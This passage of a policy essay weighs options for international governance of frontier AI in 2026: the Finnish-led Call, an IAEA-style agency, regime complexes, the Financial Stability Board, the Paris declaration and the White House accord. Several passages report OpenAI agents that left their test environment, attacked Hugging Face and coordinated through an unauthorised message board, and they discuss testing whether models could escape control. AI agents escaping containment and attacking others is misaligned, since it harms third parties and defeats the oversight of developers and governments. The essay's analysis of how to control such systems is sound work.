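The aviation comparison is weaker for border controls. Officials can inspect an aircraft when it lands, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet, and a finished product may show no sign that AI helped to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. If the country with the best models stayed outside, members would also have to give up those models or make an exception to the ban, and an exception would remove most of the pressure to join.

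The proposal called for governments to set milestones at a global summit and agree on the regime's structure within six months. It left open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, because the most powerful states have different interests in AI. One way to keep those states involved would be to copy the IAEA, which reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

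### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Three years later, the leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models were still at the stage of asking governments to consider an institution. The website of the President of the Republic of Finland, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries the full text, dated 21 September. It contains three demands, each addressed to a different group:

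- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
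- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

The institution would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra precautions. The signatories did not say where the thresholds should be, who would decide that a model had crossed one, or what the assembled states could then do. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, but it could equally mean only publishing test methods for national authorities to use.

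The Call has 22 signatories, from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, so the count of 21 or 22 countries in some accounts is too high. The Call remains open to other leaders.

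The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call by 22 September (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Russia had not signed either, so the Call began without any of the Security Council's five permanent members. Not all of the absent governments oppose international rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). France convened the meeting, and its foreign minister compared the need to regulate AI with the early days of atomic energy. China has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States, however, told the same meeting that it did not want a new global governance structure.

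The Call is therefore good evidence that a varied group of small and middle-sized countries will publicly consider a central body. But it commits them to very little, and the group does not include the governments with direct authority over the leading American and Chinese developers.

### Requests for an institution and requests for something less

The company heads and scientists who briefed the Security Council two days later mostly asked for functions without naming an organisation to perform them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions about AI and that international cooperation would be necessary, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for common standards, fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for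 governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another about threats.

Altman had gone further in February. At a summit in New Delhi, he proposed a body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Xinhua's summary of his September speech does not include that proposal. He may still support it, but governments could meet his later requests without creating a new body.

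Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common standards for testing whether models could escape control or be misused, and for a way to notify other countries of incidents that affect global security. His proposed evaluation systems would also let states verify one another's commitments. Of his proposals, this is the closest to the work of an inspectorate, although he did not ask for one by name.

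Yoshua Bengio, of the UN's scientific panel, wanted the strictest rules. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he argued that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. He wanted licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and international agreements to guarantee technical solutions that make AI safe by design. He did not say who would issue the licences.

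The risk management framework that Guterres proposed at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November has six elements, according to allAfrica: common testing, transparency, independent oversight, shared safety measures, clear safeguards and standards, and support for every country to put them into practice. Guterres insisted that the UN had the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. He wanted countries to share information about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He did not say who should provide the independent oversight.

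The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, instead urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

| Source of the request, in 2026 | Main request | New institution? |
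|---|---|---|
| Altman, February | A body similar to the IAEA | Yes |
| Signatories of the Call, 21 September | Testing, common standards, and a body for standards, verification and convening | Yes, but only to explore creating one |
| Altman, 23 September | Common standards, incident reporting and secure channels | Not in the reported requests |
| Amodei, 23 September | Narrow agreements, verification systems and testing standards | Not in the reported requests |
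| Bengio, 23 September | Licensing, insurance, incident reporting and international agreements | None named |
| Guterres, 23 November | A framework that includes independent oversight | Left open |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | Investment in AI capacity | No |

Support for the functions is thus wider than support for an institution. Advocates of a central body can reply that the functions will eventually need an institution. Testing standards go out of date as models improve, so somebody has to revise them, and somebody has to receive incident reports and compare them. This argument is partly persuasive, but an existing organisation could do some of these jobs.

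Others who share the advocates' fears think that countries should act immediately on their own. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. In *Statement*, a response to the week's events at the UN, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous development. He also wanted countries to bar companies from their markets if they fail basic safety requirements. Barring them would be close to the last step of the IAIO design, but without the common certificate. A government could do this much sooner, but a company might face a different test in every market, and countries with little expertise would have to judge frontier models for themselves.

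### Copied files and private owners

The usual objection to an inspectorate for AI is that AI is nothing like nuclear material. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has and check later whether any is missing. But a trained model is a file, so someone can copy it exactly and send the copy over the internet or carry it away on an ordinary storage device, and the original will still be in place when the inspectors return. Private companies also own most frontier models, whereas nuclear weapons began in state programmes.

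The objection about private ownership is easier to answer than the one about secrecy. Airlines and shipping companies are often private too, and governments apply international rules to them through national law, as the IAIO design would have them do for AI companies. But companies will still want to protect their secrets, and their governments may fear that inspectors will pass information to rivals. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might allow closer inspection of training runs without revealing secrets, but they present this only as a possibility.

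Supporters respond to the concern about copying by arguing that inspectors should focus on the period before a model exists. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, which requires specialised chips from a supply chain concentrated in a few countries. Large data centres are physical sites with owners and purchase records. An organisation that knew where the chips were and what the largest customers were doing with them could learn of a major training run before it produced a model. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the organisation could also examine how each one tests its models.

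This reply is strong when a new ability first appears and only the largest developers can afford to produce it, but it weakens with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $10 million to match after two years and $1 million after four. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep covering such models, but they would then have to supervise many more companies and data centres. Checking the largest sites therefore gives governments time to repair weaknesses in hospitals, banks and power grids before the ability spreads.

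Developers could also try to avoid the checks by splitting a training run between several data centres so that each stayed below the threshold. The duty to report customers would help regulators notice this, but only in countries that enforce it. Trager and colleagues are unsure how far future advances will depend on the newest chips, since better methods might let developers build dangerous systems on older ones. Their design also leaves out military AI, and they expect determined states could steal models.

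Models that developers release for anyone to download pose a separate difficulty because the copying is intentional. A licence could forbid releasing a model with dangerous abilities, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Not everyone wants such limits. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, agreed at the Security Council that global standards for disclosing incidents should be stronger, but also asked for greater use of open-source tools to keep a few companies and countries from controlling the technology.

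Inspecting computing sites would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Delangue's company either. Counting OpenAI's chips would not have revealed that its agents had left their test environment. Inspectors would have needed access to the tests and to records of what the agents did. Delangue asked that companies be required to share such records in full. The first demand in the Call comes closer to this than the proposed institution does, because it would give independent evaluators access to the models. A central body could deal with accidents of this kind only if its members granted it similar access inside the companies.

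## The case for many bodies with a small common core

Some governments and researchers would let the sectoral agencies, the clubs of rich countries and the national testing institutes keep their own AI work, and add a small common core to supply the shared evidence, comparable tests and early warnings that all of them need. Unlike a regulator, the core would have no power to give orders. Supporters consider this the best arrangement governments are likely to accept, while critics reply that such a core can do little except hold meetings.

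### Why regime complexes arise

The theory behind this view comes from climate policy. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), the American political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor asked why governments had never built one integrated climate institution. Governments had instead built a loosely connected set of bodies and agreements, including the UN climate treaties, the Montreal Protocol, the World Bank's climate programmes and clubs such as the G20. Keohane and Victor called this a regime complex and placed it between a single body with comprehensive rules and scattered institutions with no core.

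They explained it partly by states' differing interests, with powerful states supporting whichever institution suits them. Uncertainty matters too, because a government that cannot tell what a commitment will require, or whether its rivals will keep theirs, prefers to make modest promises in small groups. Old institutions also survive when new problems arise, so negotiators never start from scratch. Linkage between issues favors a single forum when governments can exchange a concession on one subject for a concession on another, as they do in trade talks.

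Most of Keohane and Victor's theory fits AI well. The leading AI powers disagree about what rules they want, nobody knows what a strict rule would cost in five years, and bodies such as ICAO and IMO existed long before frontier models. The part about linkage fits less well because every sector uses the same few models. This overlap is the main reason for wanting a central body, and according to the theory it should make integration more attractive for AI than it was for the climate.

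Writing about climate change, Robert Keohane and David Victor saw two advantages in a regime complex. The first is that different groups of states can go ahead on different subjects without waiting for the most reluctant. With AI, for example, governments could start testing models together before they agree on anything about military uses. The second is that members can rewrite one agreement as circumstances change without reopening the others.

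Keohane and Victor claimed only that a regime complex can do better than any *politically feasible* comprehensive regime, meaning a treaty that governments would actually sign, which might be very weak. They also saw little reason to expect the climate regime complex to cut emissions fast enough. A regime complex may therefore be the best arrangement available and still fail, and people who cite the theory to support a patchwork for AI should accept both points.

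The advantages also depend on conditions. Keohane and Victor proposed six criteria for judging a regime complex. Its parts should be compatible with one another (coherence) and answer to the people they affect (accountability). Its rules should be clear enough for states to know how to comply (determinacy), durable enough for investors and governments to rely on (sustainability), and consistent with the science (epistemic quality). Its benefits should be spread widely (fairness). A complex that fails these tests can do harm, because contradictory rules let states pick the forum they prefer and nobody is responsible for the gaps.

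### Strengthening what exists

In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) respond to calls for ambitious new institutions. They argue that cooperation is difficult because AI is central to competition between states, many international institutions already work badly, and governments disagree about which problems matter most. They describe the existing AI bodies as a weak regime complex and recommend strengthening it by improving coordination between these bodies and giving them more capacity. They expect progress in one body to support progress in others, and they think several bodies can keep up with a fast-moving technology more easily than one can.

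The barriers that make a new agency look difficult also make it hard to strengthen existing ones. If rivalry prevents Washington and Beijing from giving power to a new organisation, it will probably prevent them from giving more power to an old one. The better argument for existing bodies is that governments can strengthen them in small steps. A failed step loses little, whereas a failed treaty negotiation may use up years.

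The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reached a similar position in *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024. The Body considered an international AI agency and looked at precedents including the IAEA, ICAO and the Financial Stability Board, but did not recommend an agency at that stage. It said that member states might need a stronger institution, with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It set no threshold for either, so supporters and opponents of an agency could disagree about whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face met the condition.

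The Body recommended seven lighter measures instead: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It justified them largely on the grounds that existing arrangements left out many countries. Only the seven members of the G7 had joined all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, which included the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit. Another 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none.

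That count shows a serious failure of fairness and accountability by Keohane and Victor's criteria. It also weakens the claim that a patchwork is flexible, because only countries that can choose among forums have that flexibility. But the count does not show that the 118 countries would gain much from a seat at a dialogue, and joining an initiative does not show that a government follows it.

### What belongs in the core

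If most governance stays where it is, somebody has to decide which tasks are worth the trouble of doing internationally. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from GovAI, a research organisation, offers a way to choose. It identifies four factors that give states a reason to move an issue to the international level:

- Cross-border externalities: what happens in one country harms or benefits people in others.
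- Regulatory arbitrage: companies can escape a strict rule by moving to a country with a looser one.
- Uneven governance capacity: some states lack the staff or equipment to do the job alone.
- Interoperability: systems or rules have to work together across borders.

The paper applies these factors to nine policy areas in the governance of data, computing power and models. It finds strong benefits from international work in five: oversight of companies that provide computing power, content provenance (ways of showing where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and protocols for managing risk. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias reduction.

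This division makes sense. A biased hiring program mostly harms applicants in the country where the employer uses it, and that country's courts can deal with it. A model that can break into computers threatens people everywhere, and few governments can test for that ability. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, supports a similar division. She told Stokel-Walker that countries should do whatever they can nationally, and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

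Four of the five areas suit a core without formal powers, because governments can agree on a test, a label or a reporting form and use it in their own countries. The fifth, oversight of computing providers, is harder because checking what a large data centre is doing requires access to the site or its records, which a forum cannot compel. The framework measures reasons to cooperate but leaves open which organisation should do the work, so a supporter of a central body could use the same list.

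### The core that exists

Three bodies already do part of this work. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year, the panel must summarise the evidence relevant to policy without recommending policies. Its remit excludes military AI. It also publishes shorter briefs. According to the Center on International Cooperation, one from September 2026 described how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

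The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting. Stokel-Walker reports that the first, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with over 1,000 organisations represented alongside the national delegations. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the meeting cannot adopt rules. Such events can also lead to side projects. For example, France, Spain and UNICEF used a recent dialogue to form a coalition on child safety.

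The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is outside the UN. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It took its present name a year later. The founding countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members run joint tests to learn whether their methods agree. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A later exercise covered AI agents.

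| Body | What it can do | Who pays | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Publish assessments and briefs | The UN Secretariat supports it from existing resources | 2027 or 2028 |
| Global Dialogue | Bring governments and others together | The UN Secretariat supports it from existing resources | 2027 or 2028 |
| Evaluation network | Compare and improve test methods | Each member funds its own institute | No common date |

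None of the three can demand access to a model, and members can leave the evaluation network without breaking a treaty. Funding is also a weakness. A panel that depends on a Secretariat's spare capacity will struggle to keep up with companies that release new models every few months. The network can draw on more technical staff because national institutes have their own budgets, but a change of government can alter what an institute does.

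In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance moving at three levels: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's universal forums, where the other efforts might eventually meet. This is close to a textbook regime complex. The efforts may never meet at the UN, however, because nothing obliges a coalition or a pair of rivals to bring its results there.

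### The Paris declaration

The largest recent addition came on 9 November 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. Unusually, governments and AI developers both signed the resulting text, known as the Paris Call or the Paris declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three groups of commitments.

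The signatories agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and risk assessments. The text gives the existing evaluation network a role in making methods and results comparable between regions, rather than creating a new body.

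Another group of commitments concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested internally. The wording on outside evaluation is looser. Developers will support it where appropriate and proportionate, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company keep its current arrangements.

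The last group covers warnings. Signatories want rapid alert systems and a shared way of classifying incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. As for an institution, they agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it might cover.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. The list changed within a day. The Dutch government's copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The nine remaining companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch copy also includes verification among the urgent priorities,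 a word that does not appear in the Canadian copy. The declaration remains open to other signatories.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text is too weak, and it sets no shared limits on risk. This criticism is largely right. The strictest sentence commits signatories to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. In a country whose authorities have set or recognised none, a developer can comply without changing anything. The declaration is better evidence that companies will accept common vocabulary and reporting than that they will accept outside control.

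### The Financial Stability Board as a model

Supporters of a core without legal powers often point to finance. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after banks supervised by separate national regulators failed together. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, its members decide by consensus, and its secretariat in Basel has a few dozen staff. The FSB brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, and the bodies that write standards for banking and other financial sectors (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Regional groups connect it to about 70 more jurisdictions.

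The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has influence because its members have power at home. A central bank governor who agrees to a policy in Basel can help write it into the rules for domestic banks. Each year, for instance, the FSB publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the global system. National regulators then require those banks to hold extra capital, although no treaty obliges the regulators to do so.

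The Financial Stability Board (FSB) checks on its members mainly through peer review. Each review covers either one country or one subject across all members. Experts from other members' authorities, supported by the secretariat, collect answers to a questionnaire, draft findings and question the authorities concerned. The FSB then publishes the report. It cannot fine anyone, so the pressure comes from embarrassment in front of colleagues and from investors who read the report.

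Reviews can show that members have fallen short. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that a review the FSB submitted to the G20 in October 2026 identified gaps in members' arrangements for temporary public funding of failing banks. Agreed policies can also go unused in a crisis. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of following the procedure for failing banks that governments had spent years developing through the FSB.

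Members can stop a body's work altogether. Reuters reported that the FSB delivered a plan on climate risks to the financial system but paused further policy work as the United States retreated from the subject. An AI body set up the same way would face the same danger whenever a large member lost interest.

### The FSB's own work on AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) began to deal with frontier models in April 2026, when it gathered information from its members about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised fears of autonomous cyberattacks, to share among regulators and central banks (Claims Journal, 2026). A small core can do this kind of work quickly. Nobody had to negotiate a mandate first, because watching for risks to the financial system was already the FSB's job.

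In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed sound practices for boards and senior managers of financial institutions that adopt AI. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) notes that the practices were not developed to deal directly with frontier-model risks, although some would help. Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve, who chairs the FSB's supervision committee, wanted the report finished as a "U.S. G-20 deliverable" for the American presidency of the G20 (*Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The final version went to G20 ministers in October. The US government, which opposes a global governance structure for AI, was thus willing to sponsor voluntary AI guidance in a body of fellow regulators.

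In a letter published on 31 August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, addressed risks beyond banks. Frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks" (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) and so undermine confidence in the whole financial system. Bailey wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from scratch after an attack. He also asked them to prepare for several firms, or technology they share, to fail at the same time (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

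He also called on governments to support the safe release and deployment of models as a priority. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that many countries still have no rules for this. The FSB's members can make a bank keep backups, but they do not license AI developers, and the FSB promised only to look at steps "within its mandate and expertise". As a sectoral body, it noticed a frontier risk early and raised it with the governments of the largest economies, but it had to ask them to deal with the source.

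### Carney's technology stability board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a board for technology similar to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. He explained his reasoning to reporters in Ireland in June 2026, after a US export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Carney compared dependence on a few powerful models with the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. He warned of both the misuse of a model and its sudden loss, which one government's export decisions can cause.

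Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed an AI safety organisation with his international counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, Carney urged governments to coordinate their oversight of AI, and he proposed monitoring methods and the sharing of lessons from incidents. He had met Chinese President Xi Jinping the day before, and the Canadian account of that meeting records an agreement to strengthen cooperation but no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

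A board of this kind could borrow several of the FSB's methods. It could publish a list of developers whose failure or misuse would cause damage across borders, and those developers would face stricter national requirements. It could also review how each member supervises its developers, and collect warnings as the FSB did with Mythos. The United States and China both belong to the FSB, so a board with the same membership would include the two governments missing from the Paris declaration and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

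The comparison with finance fails because most governments have no frontier AI regulator comparable to their bank regulators, which had licensing powers, inspectors and decades of common standards before the FSB existed. AI safety institutes can test models but usually cannot order a developer to change one, and a board made up of them would be much the same as the evaluation network. Finance ministers also created the FSB just after a crisis had cost their countries enormous sums, and AI has not yet produced a shock on that scale.

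### Whether such a core only convenes

This criticism is easiest to make of the UN's new forums. Tony Oweke, who helped to secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that the recent surge of attention was unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. He said companies had called for governments to work together but had failed to take part meaningfully when the UN discussed AI. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer, said that a few companies and the governments that host them control the brakes. Discussion has increased, however. In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

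Defenders of a small common core can answer that bringing countries together is sometimes the hard part. Countries that have never discussed AI internationally cannot agree on what counts as an incident, and without a common definition they cannot use one another's reports. Similarly, if a government and a developer dispute how an accident happened, other countries can rely on an account from independent experts.

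The FSB provides a better answer because its policies do change what banks have to do, through authorities that can already revoke a licence or raise a capital requirement. The equivalent for AI would be a national regulator that bars a model from its market because the evaluation network's tests showed a danger, or a government that makes the Paris reporting promises compulsory. Macron's proposal to make companies accept the declaration's principles before they enter a market would be such a step. Until some government takes one, the core supplies information to people who have no duty to use it.

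The core could also become an excuse. A government that has attended the dialogue and signed a declaration can say that it is acting, and pressure for anything stricter may fade. The review of the UN's two bodies will be an early test. Oweke thinks it could give them "more teeth" to start work on norms and principles, but they would still be far from inspecting anyone. Any member state can bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time, without waiting for the review. But member states would have to want a stronger core, and so far they have mostly agreed to explore one.

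## The case against any international regulator

Some governments worry that even a common core without powers could acquire them later. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council* reports that he also said worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He wanted allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits instead.

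The speech restated existing policy. In February Kratsios had told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, and according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) he blamed "bureaucracies and centralised control". Russia took a partly similar position at the Council. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that its representative said states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments. Since national control appeals to governments that mostly do not answer to voters as well as to those that do, the case for it needs better reasons than sovereignty alone.

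### Reasons to keep the rules at home

The most principled objection is that an international regulator would be less accountable to voters than a national legislature. Rules on AI balance safety against price, privacy, jobs and military strength, and people disagree about how much of each they want. Voters can remove a legislator who gets the balance wrong, but the officials of an international agency answer to a board of member states, many of them not democracies. Supporters of an agency can reply that a treaty binds a democracy only after its own institutions accept it. That gives voters a say at the start, but less of one later if the agency can change its rules without a new ratification, as it would need to do to keep up with AI.

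National authorities can also act sooner. The United States did not have to persuade any other government before it imposed the export ban that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026, whereas the IMO's binding rules for autonomous ships will have taken fourteen years if they arrive on time. Separate national rules also help while nobody knows which rules work, because governments can compare results and copy what succeeds. A mistake in a worldwide rule would be harder to notice and to undo. The export ban is evidence only of speed, however, since customers abroad lost the models without any say.

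Another risk is that the wrong parties, such as rival states, would end up running the regulator. The Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI set out to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The worry has some basis. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition in the ITU. But states that take part can compete for influence. In 2022 Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, beat a Russian candidate for the leadership of the ITU by 139 votes to 25.

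An international regulator could also end up serving today's AI companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often by keeping newcomers out. A licence for frontier training could work this way, because an established developer can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and security over a much larger revenue than a newcomer has. A worldwide licence would keep newcomers out more effectively than a national one, since they could not escape it by moving. However, the argument applies to any rules that large companies help to write, including voluntary ones.

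Finally, a few states can make agreements without creating an organisation to run them. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link through a short memorandum in 1963. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their navies at sea, and officers from both sides met regularly to review what had gone wrong. They also verified the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles themselves, by inspecting each other's sites while they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

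These are good precedents for inspection without an agency, but they had only two parties that mattered, and each could count the other's missiles. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and no neutral body existed to judge the accusation. As the cost of training an AI model of a given ability falls, more countries can build one, so an agreement between two of them would cover less of the problem each year.

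### The White House accord

Two days after the Council met, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as isolated in insisting that American AI development should accelerate without ground rules from governments. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

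The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. This monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not break into systems. Second, an internal team checks the controls. Third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

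The text had no dates. The administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team | Form it | – |
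| External auditor | Hire one | – |
| Board committee | – | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

Much of this is sensible. The accord covers training and internal testing, where the 2026 accidents with AI agents began. Google and Meta signed it, though they stayed out of the Paris declaration six weeks later. If the companies keep to the dates, auditors will be at work about three months after the signing, faster than any treaty could manage.

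But nothing obliges the companies to follow the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The accord states that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim" to hold a board meeting. Each company hires its own auditor, which reports to the company's board.

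The accord is also in tension with the reasons for keeping rules at home. Congress did not vote on it, so voters have no more control over its contents than they would over an international agency's rules. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which gives established companies the kind of influence Stigler warned about. The argument from democratic accountability supports national laws, but it gives much less support to the approach the United States has chosen, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as an instruction to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

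### The incident channel with China

The administration does accept that it needs to discuss some risks with Beijing. After a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, and that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

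On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. The two countries can discuss these useful subjects without accepting an outside authority.

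The definition of a serious incident remains unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had tied the dialogue to a meeting between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The talks had not yet taken place as of 17 November, the day before the summit opened, so the channel is best treated as an agreement in principle.

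A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how much the missing terms matter. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Both sides could recognise such an incident. For AI, an official would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about an event such as the attack on Hugging Face, and on which of the attack's five days to do so.

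The official would also have to know about the attack. A government can pass on only what its companies tell it, and the dated commitments under the White House accord do not include reporting incidents to the government. So the channel depends on domestic reporting rules, even though it needs no international organisation.

### How the internet avoided a treaty organisation

Opponents of an international regulator have a better precedent in the internet, which became a worldwide system without one. It still needed some central coordination. Computers find one another by numerical addresses and people find them by names such as un.org, so somebody has to make sure that no address or name goes to two holders. For years the American computer scientist Jon Postel oversaw much of this work from the University of Southern California, under contracts with the US government.

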